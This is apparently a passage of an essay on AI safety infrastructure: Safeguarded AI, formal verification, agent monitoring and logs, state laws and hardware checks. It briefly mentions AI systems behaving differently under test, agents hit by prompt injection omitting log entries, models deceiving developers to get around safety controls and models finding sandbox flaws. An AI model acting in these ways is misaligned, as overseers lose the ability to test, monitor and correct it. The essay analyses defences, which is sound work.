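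Small chances of error in the model also add up over time. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that is safe according to the model stays safe for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With a one-in-a-million chance of error each minute, the guaranteed probability of staying safe for a year (525,600 minutes) is only 59%.

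They still prefer this to relying on tests alone. A car that drives a million miles without a failure probably fails less than once per million miles, but only on roads like those in the test. Testers can also miss a rare fault, and an AI system might recognise a test and behave differently during it.

### How Britain's programme changed course

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is putting £59 million into Safeguarded AI, a programme David Dalrymple started in 2024 to make such designs practical. He wanted to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. He also hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through verifiers of this kind, which the programme calls gatekeepers.

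The programme had planned to fund a team to train specialised models for this work. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that he stopped selecting a team because general-purpose models were improving faster than he had expected and would soon have many of the same abilities. Nora Ammann, who succeeded him as director, reported in the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that £18 million went to software tools instead. She also judged that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

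ARIA also dropped a second round of projects on physical systems. According to its *Safeguarded AI*, the agency had thought the riskiest models might not become openly available, but the pace of progress had proved this wrong. It now concentrates on cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, where connections that once had their own wires now run over the internet.

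The programme's results so far are mostly groundwork. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists work on the mathematics of modelling uncertain systems, some of it complete. A team led by the company HASH interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical supply chain and built mathematical models of how it works. The tools, which will be open source, are still in development. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

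The new plan is much easier to adopt than the original. An AI company that put its best model behind a gatekeeper would lose customers to competitors that did not, so the original plan needed either broad agreement or a law. A water company that installs a verified firewall is better protected immediately, whatever anyone else does. But the firewall only keeps attackers out. It does not achieve the original plan's aim of limiting what powerful AI systems do elsewhere.

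### Whether anyone can specify safety

The refrigerator is an easy case because safety means keeping a single measurable quantity, temperature, between two limits. A rule that an assistant must never harm anyone would need formal definitions of harm and of causing it. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that whether advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the world, and that people disagree about borderline cases.

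A measurable substitute for a goal can fail when a capable system pursues it. Suppose a hospital requires its AI scheduler to keep the average wait below an hour. The scheduler could comply by booking many minor cases quickly while leaving a few seriously ill patients to wait all day.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies to detailed critiques by Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Dickson argues that proofs apply only to "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. His example is the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal methods to check the onboard software but had no proof that the landing would succeed or that a transistor would not fail.

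The reply to Dickson's objection is that a model can be rough as long as its limits are correct. The refrigerator's model only has to establish that warming will not exceed 0.5 °C a minute; it doesn't have to predict the temperature. This answers part of the objection, but engineers still have to choose the limit. If they set it high enough to include an open door, no controller with that compressor could be proved safe, and if they set it lower, the proof leaves out a common accident.

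The two sides also disagree about DNA synthesis machines, which could help someone make a dangerous virus. Dickson thinks proving a sequence harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes a narrower test, checking whether any protein in the virus could help it enter a human cell. The test would reject some useful gene therapies, but would not need to predict the course of a disease. It would also miss a sequence that codes for a toxin, since a toxin can do harm without infecting anyone. Hatfield-Dodds says in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the biology such proposals require is far beyond the state of the art.

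Supporters of the approach accept that it doesn't suit chatbots, or problems that depend on what particular people will do. They recommend starting with bounded domains where the science is well understood, such as electricity grids and supply chains. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked what fraction of economically valuable work such domains cover. The answer matters because companies make money from assistants and agents that do almost anything a customer asks. Bounded domains are a sensible place to start, and a safer grid would be useful even if the method never extends beyond them, but this work doesn't yet offer a way to oversee a general-purpose agent.

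### Cheaper proofs

Formal verification has become much cheaper. Smith notes in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) that it was long too expensive for almost everyone. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that its model Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic did the work with Theorem, a formal methods company.

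The proofs total about 180 million lines. At the seL4 team's pace, writing them would have taken nearly 10,000 person-years. This comparison exaggerates the labor saved, because AI-written proofs may be wordier and the seL4 proof covered everything the kernel does, but even so, no company would have paid people to do the work.

Anthropic also avoided most of the work of writing specifications. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program many unusual inputs to see if it crashes. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) explains that software converted these tests into formal specifications. Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 MB could cause a failure. In the process, it found hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed and prepared fixes for them.

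This worked because nearly every program should avoid memory errors, so one kind of specification suits them all. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format matches the format's published standard, which engineers had written decades earlier. No comparable document describes how an AI agent should treat a customer. Even a library with no memory errors can do the wrong thing, such as sending a file to the wrong person.

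AI can help write specifications too, but nobody can fully automate checking that a specification means what its author intended. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that when AI translates ordinary language into formal rules, the rules usually have correct syntax but often the wrong meaning. For example, a model might turn "keep the vaccines below 8 °C" into a rule about the average temperature. The verifier could then prove that a refrigerator is safe even though it reaches 12 °C every afternoon.

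*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) argues that machine checking is now essential to productivity because people can't review code as fast as AI writes it. Its author, a formal methods specialist working alone with AI, doesn't claim that others would get the same results. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) say that specification and modelling have become the bottleneck now that proofs are easier to produce. They work for a company that sells help with both, but Ammann reaches much the same conclusion. She writes that as AI does more of the proving, trust rests more on the specifications and assumptions, so people need to examine these with particular care.

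In terms of adoption, Anthropic's project looks more like Capsicum than a gatekeeper. A library's maintainer can accept a bug fix immediately, and every program that uses the library benefits at its next update without changing its own code.

### Monitoring and records of what agents do

For general-purpose agents, companies mostly rely on runtime monitoring, which checks actions as an agent takes them. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* found that this was the only approach in its survey with demonstrated use in real products. Monitoring's guarantees cover only one or a few steps.

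A series of permitted steps can still end badly. Suppose Nina's agent cancels her flight to book an earlier one. If the monitor then blocks the new booking because it exceeds her budget, Nina is left without a flight. The survey describes a study of agents that carry out transactions, in which blocking most unsafe actions did not reliably lead to the agents completing the task safely.

Monitoring also misses anything not connected to it. In 2026, an outside review found gaps in one AI laboratory's monitoring coverage, which the laboratory then extended.

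*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) compares the shared systems that agents will need with HTTPS on the web. These systems would have three functions: attributing actions to agents and their users, shaping how agents interact, and detecting and remedying harm. Attribution can help people work out what happened when monitoring fails. It includes linking an agent to a person or company that is legally responsible for it, and certifying facts such as which tools it can use.

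Agent credentials let a service decide whether to accept a request, and activity logs let an investigator reconstruct a chain of requests afterward. If Nina's agent hires another company's agent to find a hotel, and that agent uses a booking service, the investigator needs records from all three and a way to match them. The software around each agent should write the log, rather than the agent itself, because an agent influenced by a prompt injection might leave something out.

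A company can use its own log straight away to find and correct its agents' mistakes. Tracing requests between companies works better as more companies keep compatible logs. If half of all companies keep them, and each link in a chain is independent, a chain through four companies can be fully traced only 6% of the time (0.5^4). At 90% adoption, this rises to 66%.

Incentives are also a problem, because the person who most needs the record is usually the one who was harmed, while the company that keeps it may be giving its opponents evidence. GovAI's *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?* argues that private companies have strong reasons to build most agent infrastructure, because it makes their products more valuable. It expresses less confidence that they have enough reason to make it secure and interoperable. Private incentives seem likely to fall short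 for logs that cross company boundaries.

The IETF discussed the subject at its San Francisco meeting in November 2026, in a "birds of a feather" session called Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT). Engineers use these sessions to discuss a problem before deciding whether to form a working group, so a common standard is probably some way off. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, considers liability perhaps the best reason to identify agents. If an agent exceeds its budget or buys something its user had forbidden, a record of who gave it what authority would help settle who should pay.

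Flanagan also warns about privacy. A browsing history might show that someone looked at several airlines, while an agent's instructions could reveal that they need a flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. Services that use the same identifier for an agent could combine what they know. One partial remedy is to keep detailed logs separate and let investigators join them only after an incident.

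Requirements could also depend on the stakes. AI Frontiers points out that people need identification to open a bank account but not to pay cash in a shop, and proposes similar distinctions for agents. An agent could then search for hotels anonymously but would have to be traceable to make a large bank transfer.

### What three states require

Some oversight duties fall on the companies that develop the most powerful models. Several of these companies had already published safety frameworks voluntarily, describing how they test for dangerous abilities and what they will do if they find them. Three American states have since made such frameworks compulsory:

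| Date | State and law | Main duties of large developers |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | California, SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| January 2027 | New York, RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| January 2027 | Illinois, SB 315 | Duties similar to those in the other two states |
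| 2028 | Illinois, SB 315 | Have an independent audit every year |

California's law covers developers that have used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train a model, and its heaviest duties apply to those with over $500 million in annual revenue. New York uses the same revenue threshold. In California, a critical incident includes losing control of a model in a way that causes death or injury. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. If an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to report it instead of 15 days.

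The three laws do not set a technical standard for safe AI. In California, a company writes its own framework and can be fined for breaking it, so a company that promises little can comply easily. Fines are also small for businesses of this size, so publicity may be the stronger incentive. California and New York can each impose up to $1 million for a first violation, at most 0.2% of the revenue of a company above the threshold.

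Another weakness of incident reports is that a company can report only what it notices. An outside auditor can look for problems the company has missed, or check whether it follows its framework. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes Illinois's law as the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large developers. The audits start two years after California's duties did, which is a long time when new models appear every few months.

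These laws avoid the adoption problems of agent logs. Like the laws on labelling AI-made media, they place duties on a few large companies, each of which can comply without waiting for the others. A single state's law can also make a framework public everywhere. But the laws don't cover developers beyond the reach of these states, and a regulator applying California's training threshold has to rely largely on the developer's own figures.

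### Checking large training runs in hardware

Computer chips could provide evidence that doesn't depend on a developer's word. The property to check can also be much simpler than human harm, such as a number of operations or a location. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of proving that a group of computers did less than an agreed amount of training. Such checks fall between the clean-slate designs and the added layers because the rule is precise enough to verify, but millions of existing chips weren't designed for verifying it.

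An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip released in 2022, can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and training typically uses about 40% of that capacity. A training run of 10^26 operations would therefore need about 32,000 H100s for 90 days. With cooling and other equipment, they would draw roughly 45 megawatts, which is hard to hide from inspectors. But inspectors can't tell from power use whether the chips are training a new model or serving customers.

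Installed chips can also provide evidence of their location. A trusted server sends a chip a message, and the chip replies with a signature from its own key. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the server sending its message, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Recent AI chips can sign a statement about the software they are running, a feature called remote attestation. Nvidia added it for customers who want to keep their data private from the cloud companies whose machines they rent.

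Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that inspectors check the training itself by having chips occasionally record a fingerprint of the model they are working on. The developer would keep its training data, code and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would pick chips at random, match their fingerprints to the developer's records and repeat small parts of the training to confirm that the records were genuine. If a developer used 5% of its chips for a secret run, a check of 60 random chips would have a 95% chance of including at least one chip from that run.

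Manufacturers might be able to add this recording to some installed chips through a software update. But the inspected company owns the chips and can open them. In a 2025 attack called TEE.fail, researchers used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from modern server processors, which let them forge attestations. Attestation today is therefore reasonable evidence about a cooperative company, but much weaker evidence about one determined to cheat.

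Stronger checks require new hardware. One design, flexHEG, would seal each AI chip in an enclosure with a separate security processor that checks whether the chip follows agreed rules. Opening the enclosure would destroy the keys inside, so the chip could no longer produce valid proofs. This would also help answer Dickson's question of how anyone can know that a proof describes the machine in front of them.

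New chips take several years to design, and owners commonly expect to use them for five or six years. Adding new chips would reduce the share of computing power without the feature faster than replacing old ones would. If the world's AI computing power doubled every year and all new chips had the feature, the older chips would make up only an eighth of the total after three years. They would still work, though, and a million H100s without the feature could carry out about 30 runs of 10^26 operations each at the same time.

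How much this matters depends on the size of the runs governments want to check. A run of 10^28 operations would need about 3.2 million H100s for 90 days, so old chips would soon be of little use for secretly matching the largest models. Old chips would still be a problem for any rule with a fixed, lower threshold.

Chip owners have little reason to pay for hardware that lets others inspect them. Manufacturers could make it more attractive by using the same security processor to protect customers' data and valuable models from theft, as they already do with attestation. A mandate would need to cover only a few companies, because a handful of firms design most advanced AI chips and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them.

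## How the AI setting differs from the internet's

AI chips depend on fewer companies than the internet's protocols ever did, so the internet's history is a poor guide to AI in this respect. Some differences between the internet and AI make retrofits easier, so the difficulty of securing the internet's protocols is not a reliable lower bound on the difficulty agent protocols could face, although Bucknall and colleagues treat it as one.

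### Faster growth

Bucknall and colleagues cite a count of over 70,000 potential MCP servers in February 2026, about 15 months after MCP's release. The internet took roughly two decades from the ARPANET's opening in 1969 to reach as many hosts. It was still smaller, at around 60,000 computers, in November 1988, when a graduate student named Robert Morris released a self-copying program that disabled over 6,000 of them and showed how much the network relied on trust.

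Early design choices may therefore become difficult to change sooner. The internet's engineers had years to notice mistakes before many people depended on it, whereas MCP's maintainers had months.

But the comparison exaggerates the difference. Connecting a computer to the internet in 1988 took money and an institution's support, while anyone can now create an MCP server in an afternoon and abandon it the next day. Many of the servers in one of Padilla's scans disappeared within days. Unlike abandoned servers, those that companies rely on every day make a protocol harder to change, but nobody seems to have counted them separately.

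### Control over defaults

A few companies make the leading models and the applications most people use to access them. If Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all made their applications refuse MCP servers with careless client registration, most server owners would have to fix the problem or lose their users. Browser makers had similar power over websites, but nobody had it over the whole domain name system. Retrofits are easier in the AI setting because a handful of companies can push adoption past the threshold by themselves.

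They have no power over people who run open-weight models on their own computers. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that these models trailed the leading ones in cyber skills by less than the 6 to 10 months it had measured in 2025, though the gap may have changed with the large advances since. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) partly blames "cheap, capable open models" for making attacks less expensive. Safer defaults can protect users of popular products, but they don't restrain attackers who use something else.

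### Who governs MCP

Anthropic donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, in December 2025. The Agentic AI Foundation's top membership tier, platinum, is limited to eight members, and the same eight have held those places since the launch: AWS, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Each gets a guaranteed seat on the Governing Board and full voting rights on key decisions for a fee of $350,000. Each also appoints one member of the committee that reviews new projects.

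Gold members of the Agentic AI Foundation pay $200,000 and share one board seat. In February 2026 the foundation announced 18 new gold members, including American Express, Huawei and Red Hat, along with 79 silver members, who have no seat (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026).

For the foundation's first three years, Anthropic, Block and OpenAI can each veto changes to its charter, because they contributed its original projects. MCP also has its own two lead maintainers, who are appointed for life and have final authority over the protocol. Only they can propose changes to how MCP is governed.

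The IETF distributes power much more widely:

| | IETF | Agentic AI Foundation and MCP |
|---|---|---|
| Who can take part | Anyone | Anyone can contribute to MCP, but votes in the foundation depend on the membership tier |
| Who chooses the leaders | Mostly a committee of ten randomly selected contributors | Platinum members appoint eight board members and gold members choose one; MCP's core maintainers join by invitation |
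| Length of service | Mostly two-year terms | For life, in the case of MCP's lead maintainers |
| How the community can remove a leader | Twenty eligible participants can petition for a recall committee | It can't |

In practice the IETF is less open than its rules suggest. Bucknall and colleagues cite research that found the most influential 10% of contributors wrote 32–42% of its draft standards between 2010 and 2019, and many of these contributors work for large technology companies. But a company can't buy a permanent seat in the IETF's leadership.

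A small group can make security decisions quickly, whereas OSI's committees were slow. The foundation's leading members can also carry out their decisions, since several of them make the main AI applications. Bucknall and colleagues accept that concentrated power may help security for this reason. But a company that can fix a problem may still lack a reason to. Anthropic, for example, declined to change how MCP starts local servers. Bucknall and colleagues also warn that MCP's leaders could favour their employers' products or block a security measure their employers dislike, though they don't accuse anyone of having abused their position. Developers who object could copy the code and start a rival protocol, but many of the companies that might support one already belong to the foundation.

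Action will probably be fast on security measures that burden the eight companies little, and slow on those that would lose them users. A few changes could improve accountability without much delay. The core maintainers of PyTorch, a popular AI software library, can remove its lead maintainer by a large majority. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation, also part of the Linux Foundation, has a separate board for companies that use its software but don't sell it.

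### Cheaper rewriting

Past designers had to assume that replacing a large program would take years. Jarred Sumner's program Bun, which runs JavaScript, had 535,496 lines of Zig. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that a small team would have needed a full year to move it to Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. He did it in 11 days with Claude. Two more copies of the model reviewed each change for faults, and Bun's existing tests made about a million checks. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun. Anthropic reports that 19 new faults appeared after the switch, all since fixed, which is about one for every 28,000 lines of the original.

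Other companies have done similar work. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) reports that GitHub moved the software that runs its Copilot agent to 800,000 lines of Rust, which was not practical before AI agents. *From Translation to Superset* (Wang and Sengupta, 2026) describes using AI to turn 648,000 lines of Rust into 41,000 lines of Python. *SDAD* (2026) summarises a study at Google in which three developers made 595 changes across 39 migrations. AI wrote about three-quarters of the changes, and the work took roughly half as long as before.

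Checking translated software has become harder than writing it. *CodeMeepo* (2026) notes that developers who move software between programming languages spend most of their effort confirming that the new version behaves like the old one. Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026) describes this problem in the service customers use to reach Claude. Claude wrote a first version of the core code in about a week, but users often rely on quirks that no test covers, so engineers had to compare the new service with the old one.

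A migration's success also depends on the program's size and the quality of its tests. *Hybrid LLM–Deterministic Pipelines for Enterprise-Scale Code Migration at Bloomberg* (Corchero, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that on one benchmark, AI completed 91.3% of migrations for projects under 10,000 lines and 15.3% for those over 50,000. Bun was ten times larger than that upper threshold, but had unusually thorough tests.

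Corchero and colleagues' own project shows what happens when one team writes changes that other teams have to accept. They used AI to prepare 2,333 updates to Bloomberg's internal software and sent each to the team that owned the code. At least two months later, the outcomes were:

| | C++ build files | Python packages |
|---|---|---|
| Updates proposed | 2,039 | 294 |
| Accepted | 34.2% | 10.5% |
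| Rejected | 8.1% | 21.8% |
| No decision | 57.7% | 67.7% |

The C++ updates probably did better partly because the software had already built and tested them, whereas many faults in the Python updates would appear only when the owners deployed them. Neither project was urgent, and some teams that rejected an update later made the change themselves, so the figures understate the updates' usefulness. Even so, most teams hadn't decided after two months, although they all worked for the same company and had already received the new code.

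Agreement between companies is even harder. In the adoption threshold model, AI lowers the cost c but doesn't change the benefit of adopting alone. In the earlier example (c = 4, s = 1, b = 10), if writing code was half the cost and AI eliminated that half, c would fall to 2 and the threshold from 30% to 10%. The first adopter would still lose. IPv6 is an extreme case. Nearly every computer already has the software, but many networks still don't use it. AI could add Hardt's AAuth to an airline's website in a weekend, but the airline would still have to decide whose person servers to trust and who pays when an agent buys the wrong ticket.

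AI-assisted migration therefore helps most where missing software was the main obstacle. AI could now do much of the rewriting that KeyKOS and EROS required, but it would help DNSSEC much less, since owners of unsigned domains mostly lack a reason to sign.

### Models that change every few months

The internet's designers could rely on the behaviour of TCP for decades, and the people who used the internet changed little. Bucknall and colleagues point out that human susceptibility to scams is fairly stable, whereas companies replace the models inside agents every few months. An update may remove an old weakness or introduce a new one, so it is hard to predict how much risk will remain after engineers secure the protocol.

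A patch for one model's weakness can quickly become useless. Corchero and colleagues spent weeks writing software to compensate for poor analysis by Claude Sonnet 4.5, then needed it less when they moved to Claude Opus 4.6. A safety filter tuned to one model's mistakes could also become less useful, or could fail without warning if the next model makes different mistakes.

Principled designs can also rest on assumptions that stop being true. Britain's Safeguarded AI programme planned to train specialised models, but general-purpose ones improved too fast for this to be worthwhile. CaMeL accepts a loss of usefulness because models can't reliably tell instructions from data. If a later model could, much of that loss would be unnecessary. It would be more dangerous if a safeguard became too weak. For example, a sandbox that contained last year's models may have a flaw that a newer model can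 find.

Corchero and colleagues let newer models do more of the writing but never let them approve the results. Safety infrastructure can follow the same rule by keeping its checks outside the model. For example, a payment limit enforced by the bank works whichever model the agent uses. This favours designs like CaMeL's interpreter over training methods such as SecAlign. External checks may still need new policies when agents learn to do new things.

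### Cheaper attacks

Thaler and Aboba suggested that attackers ignore a protocol until it is popular. If so, its maintainers have time to add security after it starts to spread. AI may shorten that period by making attacks easy enough to be worth using on small targets.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into AISI's hardest simulated company network without human help. AISI had spent five months building and securing the network, which followed many recommended practices and had no deliberately planted way in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. In April,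 the best model had completed a much easier test in only 3 of 10 attempts.

The test shows that following good practice may no longer be enough to protect a network that nobody is watching. It doesn't show what an ordinary customer could do with either model, or how a company with an alert security team would fare, because AISI had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

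Most real attacks still use simpler methods. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Martin (2026) reports that the NCSC had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, but none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. Measures that organisations can install today would have stopped many of these attacks. Defenders can also use AI to find flaws before attackers do. The NCSC's head said that the Linux kernel project had fixed more than a thousand in a single month (Martin, 2026). But each fix protects only those who install it, and attackers can study it to learn how to attack everyone else.

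Attacks that take little effort strengthen the case for both incremental and clean-slate approaches, because they make it more urgent to fix known weaknesses and reduce the value of a defence that only works most of the time.

### How much time is left

HTTPS took about five years to spread even after free certificates became available and browsers began pushing sites to adopt it. AI infrastructure may have less time. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. On that schedule, Illinois's audits and California's rule for cameras and phones, both of which start in 2028, could come too late to affect the transition.

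Their main evidence comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. METR thought anything from 1.3 to 3 times was plausible, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. Forecasts based on such figures can change quickly. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines were only slightly shorter than before, and even their most aggressive model then gave less than a 4% chance of the acceleration they now estimate for November. It would be risky to choose a design that makes sense only if one date is right.

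The choice between a patch and a new design depends on the time horizon. Suppose a patch is ready today and prevents half of all harm, while a new design takes three years to deploy and then prevents 95%. If harm arrives at a steady rate over H years, the patch prevents 0.5H years' worth of harm and the new design prevents 0.95(H − 3). The patch prevents more harm if H is less than about 6.3.

Over ten years, the new design alone prevents 6.65 years' worth of harm, and adding the patch for the first three years raises this to 8.15. But the patch may make people less willing to finish the new design, as NAT did with IPv6. In this example, the patch is worth having unless it delays the new design by more than about three years and four months.

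These averages are misleading if a single failure, such as the theft of a dangerous model, could be irreversible. A defence with a 90% chance of stopping each attempt has a 12% chance of stopping 20 independent attempts, while one with a 99.9% chance of stopping each has a 98% chance of stopping them all. Stronger guarantees are therefore more valuable when failures are severe, but only if they are in place before the attempts begin. When time is short, it makes sense to seek them for something small, such as the computers that store a model, and to use quicker measures elsewhere. Deliberately slowing AI development would leave time to protect more.

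### Which designs people remember

The older histories may also mislead because famous protocols are unrepresentative. People study TLS because it succeeded and OSI because governments spent so much on it, while many small proposals failed and left little record.

Suppose 16 of 20 successful protocols were incrementally deployable. These successes alone don't show whether incremental deployability helped, because we also need to know how common it was among failed protocols. If 144 of 180 failed protocols were incrementally deployable too, the success rate was 10% with or without that property. If only 54 were, the rate was 23% with it and 3% without it.

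The bias could also make clean-slate designs look worse than they are. People notice when an ambitious replacement for the internet fails, but few remember an optional extension that nobody used. Clean-slate systems that work inside one company may also go unnoticed because outsiders never have to deal with them.

The explanations for each case are more useful than a count of successes. Operators could see that NAT immediately saved them addresses, and that reason for adopting it would hold even if historians had overlooked many other protocols. Researchers can also collect better evidence on AI, because most proposals are recent enough to follow from the start. They could take every agent-related draft submitted to the IETF in 2026, including those that expire unnoticed, record who would have to change first, and check in a few years which ones people use.
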